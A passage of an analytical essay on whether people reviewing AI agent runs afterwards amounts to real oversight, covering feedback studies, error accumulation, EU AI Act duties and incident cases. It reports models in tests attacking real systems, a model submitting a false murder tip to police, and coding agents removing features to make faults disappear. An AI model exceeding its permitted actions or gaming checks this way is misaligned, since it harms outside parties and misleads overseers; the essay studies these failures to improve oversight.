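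When people step in, they often supply knowledge that the agent lacks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

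*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of the agents' proposed fixes were rejected, and it counts the comments on them as wasted. That is too harsh, because a comment may have exposed a bad fix. Rejection also doesn't always mean that the agent failed. Of the 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, only 126 showed a clear failure by the agent. Others were duplicates or had gone inactive, for example, and 117 had no visible reason for rejection.

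AI reviewers can write the comments instead, but their record so far is not encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Projects may leave less promising changes to AI reviewers, so poor comments are not necessarily the cause of the lower merge rate.

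Some developers would rather comment on the agent's instructions than on its code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) analysed 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests. Eighteen would keep or extend pull requests, and 11 would replace them with another unit of work. The proposals include "prompt requests", in which people submit or review the prompt. In the supplier case, a reviewer would change "look up prices" to "look up prices valid this quarter" and let the agents produce a new table. This corrects the cause, but the reviewer still has to check the new table.

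### Separating discussion from authorised work

The buyer might only want to ask, "Is the price in row 3 still valid?" An agent that treats every comment as an order could start a new search, change the table or write to the supplier. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) presents a system that separates discussion from work. The system answers a question without creating a task. When someone with permission explicitly delegates work, it creates a task with an identifier that links the request, the assigned agent, any approval and the result.

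An approval in AZOWL covers only the exact action the person saw. If the buyer approves an order at €0.84 per carton and a follow-up comment then leads to a new price, the old approval should no longer count. Hong tested a similar case by changing a delivery address after approval. AZOWL sent nothing and requested approval again under the same task identifier. Hong did not test whether the task could be completed after a second approval.

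The tests also covered the risk that a resumed team repeats an action. In each of these trials, an outside service carried out a request, but the program stopped before it received the confirmation. The restarted program never repeated the action. It found the original receipt if the service let it look up the earlier request, and otherwise it stopped and left the matter to a person.

Hong ran 14 pairs of trials comparing AZOWL with an application built on LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents. The LangGraph application, which Hong had configured to meet the same requirements, prevented the same unwanted actions. Developers can therefore build these protections without AZOWL. Each system faced each condition only once, with invented data and mock services, so the trials show that the controls can work but not how often they would fail.

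### AGDebugger and the limits of editing a run

Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers of agent teams, who complained that they had to restart a run from the beginning to test a single change. They then built AGDebugger, a tool that saves a checkpoint of every agent before the team processes each message. The user can return to any message, rewrite it and let the team continue from there.

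The original run remains as a separate branch. An overview shows each branch as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, so the user can see where two versions diverge. The checkpoints are approximate. For the web-browsing agent, a checkpoint contains the page's address and the position on it, but not all of the page's internal state.

When a user edits a message instead of commenting on it, the agents receive the new text as if one of them had written it. The buyer, for example, would rewrite the planner's instruction to ask for prices valid this quarter, rather than tell the researcher that a price was out of date.

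In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in the two failed runs described at the beginning. Each person examined one run with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version without resets or the overview. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full one. Six people may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

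Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. To save them time, the researchers gave them a list of the errors the first group had found. Only two succeeded, but participants rated the ability to reset messages 4.9 out of 5 on average. Some said that trying out changes had taught them how the agents worked.

Participants edited messages 24 times, in three ways:

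| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the baseball question |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks, then report the at-bats in the first row |
| Simpler instructions | 5 | Identify only the player with the most walks |
| A different plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with past baseball statistics |

Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the agents' work on a web page. The agents sometimes seemed to ignore late edits, possibly because the conversation already contained many older messages. After several attempts, one participant resorted to writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". Other edits failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. The web-browsing agent handled one step per instruction, so telling it to visit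 three websites didn't work.

It was also hard to tell whether an edit had made a difference, since agents can act differently even without one. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. Current agents may follow edits more reliably than those in this study, which appeared in early 2025. But the participants knew from the start that the run had failed, as in the DiLLS study.

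### When a comment improves the result

Comments help most when they give a model information it lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model revised flawed answers with and without a user's feedback. On a set of 1,000 natural examples, the large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it. The small model resolved 26% without feedback and 53% with it.

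Precise comments can have an even larger effect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 faults in 25 pull requests. Most of the faults broke project rules that were not apparent from the code. Coding agents either looked for problems themselves or received a checking program's findings, which gave each fault's location and the goal of the repair but no solution. Each model attempted each pull request five times. An attempt counted as a repair only if the code also compiled and kept its new feature.

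| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

When given the findings, the mid-sized Sonnet repaired twice as many faults as the larger Fable did alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The agents working alone had to find the faults as well as repair them, so the gain reflects both tasks.

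The last two columns count attempts in which the agent eliminated the fault by removing what the pull request was meant to add, usually by deleting a file. The supplier team could do the same by deleting row 3, which would remove the outdated price but also the supplier. The checking program warned agents when they had deleted a new file. Without that warning, removals rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. A buyer should therefore specify what must stay as well as what must change.

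The results may overstate how well follow-up comments work, partly because Wynter's company sells the checking program. The program also found all 31 planted faults, while nine free tools together found eight. A human reviewer would probably miss some faults too, and could not comment on those.

Models don't always correct their mistakes, even when the feedback is complete and accurate. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, a second model that knew the correct one explained the mistake without revealing the solution, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy typically rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and more slowly after that, and no model became as accurate as it would have been if it had taken in all the feedback. Resistance to clear and accurate feedback caused 63–100%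 of the errors that two Claude models still made at the end, depending on the model and the subject.

The explanations still helped. One model scored 73% on a set of competition problems with detailed feedback, about 27 percentage points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Ruling out answers that a model had already tried also helped. These models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

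A follow-up comment helps much less when it gives the model no new information. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers up to five times without outside feedback and gained almost nothing after the first revision. A buyer who keeps replying "please check again" is unlikely to gain much from the third reply.

### Vague comments and long conversations

A follow-up comment usually relies on earlier messages, which models can lose track of. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into parts and revealed them one at a time. In a problem about making snowballs, for example, the model learned only in the last message that some of them melt. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when models got the whole request at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, commit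 to an answer too early and then rely on it even after new information arrived.

Newer work shows that this decline is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found it in systems that look up documents before answering, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. Combining the conversation into a single request eliminated the decline for some of these systems. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues also reduced it significantly by adding a program between the user and the model that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions.

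The software could rewrite the buyer's comment too. "The price in row 3 is out of date" might become "Find this supplier's current price, keep the other prices unless you find a newer source, and rank all the suppliers again." The buyer should see the rewritten version before the agents start, because the rewriting program could also misunderstand the comment.

### What a revision can break

Jiang and colleagues had models revise only wrong answers, so their experiment could not show revisions doing harm. In practice, the agents may change parts of the result that were right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, counts both effects separately. The *correction rate* $c$ is the share of wrong items that a revision puts right, and the *corruption rate* $\gamma$ is the share of right items that it makes wrong. If a share $p$ of the items was right beforehand, the revision improves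 the result on balance only if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma.$$

Suppose a table contains 20 prices and 19 of them are right. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is then 19, so a revision improves the table on average only if the correction rate is more than 19 times the corruption rate. Even a revision that is certain to correct the wrong price does more harm than good if each right price has more than a one-in-19 chance of becoming wrong. That limit is lower when the first result is more accurate.

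In one of Reitich's tests, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, the other model corrected 263 answers and replaced only ten right ones with wrong ones, so the effect depended on which model read the other's solutions.

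A request for review can itself cause unnecessary changes. Wynter included five pull requests with no faults, and agents working alone usually edited the code anyway. When the checking program reported nothing to correct, they left the code unchanged.

Small losses can add up over a long series of changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models of spring 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. They had lost only 3–6% after the first two edits, so a short trial would have understated the damage. The errors were few but severe, and nothing drew attention to them. The test was much harsher than a request to change one price, because the edits reorganised whole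 documents and nobody reviewed the work in between. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six older models 542 programming tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. One remedy that helped all six models was to have software rerun the earlier tests after each change. If any failed, the software restored the last working version and let the model try once more. This raised the quality of the final programs from 76% to 88% for one of the stronger models and from 32% to 47% for a weak one.

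The same precaution would work for the shortlist. Software could compare the new table with the old one and flag any price that changed without a new source. The buyer would then need to check only the flagged prices and the new ranking.

Some results are more reassuring. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), developers used three coding tools to build web applications and asked for corrections until each application passed its checks. This took an average of 0.33 to 3.33 rounds, depending on the tool and the project, and the corrections seldom broke anything else.

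### A toy model of repeated rounds

A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine over several refinement cycles. It is a toy model, and its numbers do not come from any study. Each round removes a share $f$ of the errors and adds $r$ new ones. If there were $E$ errors before the round, the number afterwards is

$$E' = (1-f)E + r.$$

With $f = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and ten errors at the start, the first round removes five errors and adds one, which leaves six. The number then falls to 4, 3 and 2.5. It approaches $r/f = 2$, where each round adds as many errors as it removes, so it never reaches zero.

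| Situation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| One error | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Ten errors, three of which the reviewer can never detect | 10 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 5.31 | 5 |

The second row is Reitich's point that revision can make a good result worse. In the third row, the reviewer and the agents deal with the other seven errors as before. The reviewer finds fewer errors after each round and may conclude that the result is nearly perfect, although the three hidden errors all remain.

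Reviewers comment only on errors they notice, so $f$ cannot be larger than the share they notice. If a reviewer notices 60% of the errors and the agents correct 80% of those, $f$ is 0.48 and the number of errors tends to about 2.1. If a reassuring summary page makes the reviewer less attentive, so that they notice only 30%, $f$ falls to 0.24 and the number of errors tends to about 4.2, even though the agents still correct 80% of the errors the reviewer notices.

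A reviewer can also use the model to decide when to stop. Another round is worthwhile if it is likely to correct more errors than it adds. Suppose the agents correct 80% of the errors that a reviewer points out and add one new error per round. A comment on two errors is then worth sending because it removes 1.6 on average, but a comment on one error removes only 0.8, fewer than the round adds. Errors also differ in importance, so correcting an outdated price that decides the ranking may justify a round that introduces a misspelled name. If the misspelled name is the only error, the buyer should correct it by hand.

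## Whether review after the run counts as human oversight

When the buyer stops sending comments and accepts the shortlist, the company gains a record that a person approved it. If the first price later proves wrong, the company can point to that person. This is fair only if the buyer had a real chance to prevent the error. The case for counting review after a run as human oversight rests on four premises and a conclusion:

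1. The reviewer has the information needed to judge the run.
2. The reviewer can recognise an error in it.
3. The reviewer has time to look and the authority to reject the result.
4. The reviewer can still change the outcome.
5. It is therefore fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the outcome.

Any one premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a buyer may have a perfect record of the run but no time to read it, or have time but only the agents' own summary to read.

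### What the reviewer knows and notices

A record can omit a fact that reviewers need to judge a run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and several models attacked real systems or uploaded malicious software. The evidence of that connection was in the network's settings, so a reviewer who read the transcripts with the same false belief might have seen a successful exercise against an invented target.

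Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. The auditor can sometimes check sources outside the agents' record, though, such as network logs. Reviews of finished runs also find serious problems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

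Older and broader evidence bears on the second premise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combinations did slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system (g = −0.23), but they did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the review as showing that such teams do worse on average than either alone, which the second result contradicts.

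The losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI system and to lose when the AI system was better. Both patterns are discouraging for a reviewer, who has to decide whether to accept work by agents that may be better at the task than the reviewer is.

However, a company usually wants to know whether reviewed work is safer than unreviewed work, and average accuracy can be misleading about this. In the first constructed example, the unaided reviewer was less accurate than someone who accepts everything unread, but stopped 14 wrong shortlists. Stopping those may matter far more than rejecting 20 good ones by mistake.

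Later work on agents is more encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone, although the people could also steer during the run. The graph display Trace2Flow roughly doubled the share of faulty runs that participants recognised, whereas the display of requirements and assumptions raised their confidence without clearly raising accuracy. How well people recognise errors therefore depends heavily on the kind of error and on what the software shows them.

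Better agents could make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain. A reviewer who has opened 200 good shortlists in a row has had no practice at finding a bad one and has good reason to look less carefully. The company can provide some of that practice by planting errors, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on the result.

### Time, authority and the chance to act

Review after the run appeals to people partly because it lets them do something else while the agent works. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent working and return later. But coming back was laborious, and one participant said it was hard to go back if they didn't check immediately.

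Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Their interviewees were experienced, heavy users in well-resourced organisations, so people who know less about agents probably find oversight harder. A reviewer can also have formal authority without being able to use it in practice. For example, a junior buyer may not feel free to reject the shortlist at half past eleven if a manager has promised a signed contract by noon.

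Employers control most of these conditions. They can run fewer tasks, treat unread results as unapproved, and let reviewers postpone a decision without first proving an error. These measures take time, and if the review takes as long as the original work, the agents save no time. It may then be more honest to give the agents less work.

The fourth premise does not hold for irreversible effects. The best reply is that a company can often set the run to end before any such effects occur, so that the review serves as an approval step.

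Nian and colleagues group protective measures by when they take effect. Before deployment, people can inspect code and settings but not the system's actual behaviour. During a run, software can observe an action and block it. Afterwards, people can gather evidence from several systems and judge it. Blocking and records can't replace each other, because blocking prevents harm while a record makes people answerable for it.

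### Who answers for a missed error?

If all four premises hold for the shortlist and the buyer overlooks the date, the buyer bears some responsibility, but not necessarily all of it. The author of the researcher agent's instructions may share it, as may anyone who chose a display that hides dates or decided that one person should review 40 shortlists a day.

Ben Green made the best-known form of this criticism before agents were in common use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies make faulty software look acceptable, create a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an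 association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

One reply is that agents can give a reviewer more to check than the software Green had in mind. A buyer can open the price list and read the date, while a judge who sees a defendant's risk score can't look up whether the defendant will reoffend. This reply holds for facts with a source, but is much weaker for an agent's judgement about which supplier seems most reliable.

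Green's remedy also leaves room for review. An agency would first have to justify using the software at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a say before adoption. A company could likewise test its reviewers on a mix of good runs and runs with planted errors. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants missed nearly half of the wrong results. If a company finds that its reviewers do the same and carries on anyway, it has accepted that risk and can hardly blame one buyer for the kind of miss it expected.

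The conclusion should therefore be narrower than the fifth line of the argument. A reviewer is responsible for errors that a competent person would probably have caught with the same display, time and authority, and the people who set those conditions are responsible for any other errors.

### A draft report, a sent payment and a thousand runs a day

The premises give different results for different kinds of work:

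| | Draft report | Sent payment | A thousand runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sources and trace, if the company keeps them | Invoice, bank statement and trace | In storage, mostly unread |
| Recognising an error | Depends on the reader's knowledge | Often easy, by comparing invoice and payment | Possible only in runs that someone opens |
| Time and authority | Usually both | Enough inside the company, but no power over the payee | Time for about 1% of the runs per reviewer |
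| Changing the outcome | Yes, until someone relies on the report | Only if the bank or the payee returns the money | Mostly for later runs |

Review after the run can be full human oversight when the output is a draft report, because the report has no effect until someone uses it, and the reader can check it, change it or discard it first. But a reader who asked for the report because they don't know the subject may not notice a missing study or an invented figure.

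An accounts clerk may see within seconds that AI agents paid €8,400 instead of €840, but the money has already gone. Review can then help with accountability and repair, but to prevent the loss, the company needs a limit that takes effect during the run. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by ServiceNow, a maker of business software, in which an agent had permission to refund less than $25. A refund of $18 went through, but separate controls blocked one of $40, regardless of what the model had concluded. The person who set that limit did more to control the payment than a clerk who reads about it the next day.

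At a thousand runs a day, it would be absurd to hold a reviewer responsible for every result. The reviewer can be responsible for the runs they opened and for reporting any pattern they noticed. Responsibility for the other runs lies with whoever decided how many to sample, which AI reader to use and what it should flag. This can still be serious oversight, but of the whole system rather than each shortlist.

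### A false murder tip and the time to detection

An error that is obvious to anyone who reads the record can still go unnoticed for months. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

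CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip was sent. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that. A more credible tip could have sent investigators after an innocent person or raised a family's hopes.

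The argument's premises don't hold in this case, because recognising the error required no expertise and Anthropic had full authority to stop its own test. Review came too late to prevent the tip to the police, but they could have discarded it the next day if someone had warned them. A warning can often still help after a harmful action, before the worst consequences follow, and review after the run is useful if it happens in that period.

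The total delay is the time until somebody notices the problem plus the time from then until the affected people hear of it. It is unclear how the 81 days divide between the two. A better search of the records shortens only the first part. Shortening the second requires a person responsible for notifying the affected people and a procedure for identifying them.

Nian and colleagues use the term *audit detection latency* for the time between a violation and its identification. In their framework, this measures the quality of an audit but doesn't determine whether the system is auditable. A system can therefore have excellent records and still leave the police uninformed about a violation for months. A company that promises auditable agents should also say how soon someone will review the records.

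Delay is most expensive when an error repeats. If a system completes $r$ runs a day, a share $p$ of them is faulty, and $T$ days pass before someone stops it, the number of faulty runs is

$$N = r\,p\,T.$$

If agents complete 1,000 runs a day and 2% are faulty, they produce 20 faulty runs in one day and 1,620 in 81 days. A reviewer who reads 12 random runs a day and recognises 70% of the errors has about a 16% chance each day of finding a faulty run. On average, the reviewer finds the first one after a little over six days, by which time the agents have completed nearly 130 faulty runs.

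Reading at random, that reviewer would have only a 1.2% chance of opening the run that contained a single strange event. Software can find rare events by searching for a type of action, such as submitting a form to an outside website, and pass those runs to a person the same day. Anthropic's larger search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. A person who spent one second on each would need more than 15 years without a break.

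Discovering a problem late can still prevent it from happening again. Anderson mentions a second incident, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the most detailed legal duties on these questions. The relevant duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems, which include certain safety-related products (Annex I) and sensitive uses (Annex III). An agent team that filters job applications would normally fall under Annex III, but one that compares carton prices would not. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work.

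*Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific details to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention tool results, the authority behind an action or protection against later changes, so a log might meet its requirements and still leave the supplier's auditor without the date of the price list.

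*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

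*Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident as soon as they identify it.

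Review after the run can meet some of these requirements better than others:

| Requirement | What review after the run contributes |
|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Nothing directly, because the software has to log as events happen |
| Monitoring and detecting anomalies | Patterns across many finished runs, but no live warning |
| Awareness of automation bias | An occasion to test it, for example with planted errors |
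| Interpreting the output | Most of what is necessary, if the reviewer can see the evidence |
| Disregarding or reversing the output | A real choice before anyone acts on it, often none afterwards |
| Intervening or stopping the system | Only a decision not to start the next run |
| Suspending use and reporting | The discovery that sets these duties in motion |

A company that oversees its agents only by reading finished runs would therefore probably fall short of Article 14 if those agents act on the world by themselves. A company whose system only ranks applicants is in a better position, because a person can disregard the ranking before it affects anybody. Article 14's phrase "the period in which they are in use" could also mean the months in which a company uses a system rather than the minutes of a single run. The duty to provide a way of stopping the system would remain on either reading.

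Article 14 of the Act includes a strict form of review after the output. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border control. This review counts as human oversight because it takes place before the deployer acts on the result.

The law leaves two gaps. First, it aims to make people aware of automation bias but sets no limit on missed errors, so a provider could warn users about overreliance and still give them a display that increases it. Second, deployers must report an incident immediately, but only once they have identified it. An organisation that takes 80 days to notice an incident and one day to report it might therefore comply with the reporting duty. Only the general duty to monitor encourages earlier discovery.

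### When the duties begin to apply

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, with a later date for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The wording of the three articles is unchanged, but the Commission can now limit the logging and oversight duties for some products whose own safety laws already provide equal protection.

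A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could cause disputes about multi-agent systems, because developers often replace the agents' model or rewrite their instructions, and it isn't obvious when such changes become significant.

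Under a weaker duty that already applies, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The European Union has made clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so an employer hasn't necessarily broken the law if one of its buyers can't read a trace.

### An Australian recommendation on accountability

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents do tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible, according to a summary of recommendation 22 by Neely, a business consultant. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) report in *From patchwork to playbook* that Parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026. The committee presented its final report on 24 November.

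This recommendation isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how a company should divide responsibility among its staff. But under it, the ceramics company couldn't blame the researcher agent for the contract, whether or not a buyer had reviewed the shortlist. The EU's rules are much more detailed about the tools and people that oversight needs. The Australian principle is broader, since it would also cover carton prices.

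Neely argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts a summary or books a meeting, where formal records would be "governance theatre", but that proper records become necessary when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. This is a sensible first division, although a draft medical leaflet that nobody checks closely can do more harm than a wrong refund of $18.

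### An illusion of accountability, or the form people practise?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual way of reviewing agents, through displays that describe and summarise the agent's plan and actions, creates "an illusion of accountability". These displays tend to be either too long to read or too short to reveal an error. The reviewer approves a sensible process, the company files the approval, and everyone involved believes that somebody has checked the result.

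The criticism is strongest when the approval itself affects what happens next. The finance department may scrutinize an approved shortlist less than one marked "unchecked". If the buyer read only the summary, the review then weakens a safeguard without adding another. Until a company has tested its reviewers, it might do better to record what the buyer checked, such as the arithmetic and one of three sources.

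The opposing position is that review after the run does count as oversight. It was the form of oversight that the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues discussed most, and the researchers criticise governance frameworks for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. A rule requiring constant live attention would probably create another illusion of oversight, with people keeping a window open while looking at something else. Review after the run also lets people see the whole result, compare it with other runs and ask a colleague.

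Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important even as models improve, because people often decide what they want only while the task is under way. They also think displays can improve by starting from the required outcome and making the evidence easy to reach.

The two positions differ less about facts than about what a company may claim. Reading finished runs catches some errors, but it gives an illusion of oversight when a company treats it as proof that the runs contain no errors.
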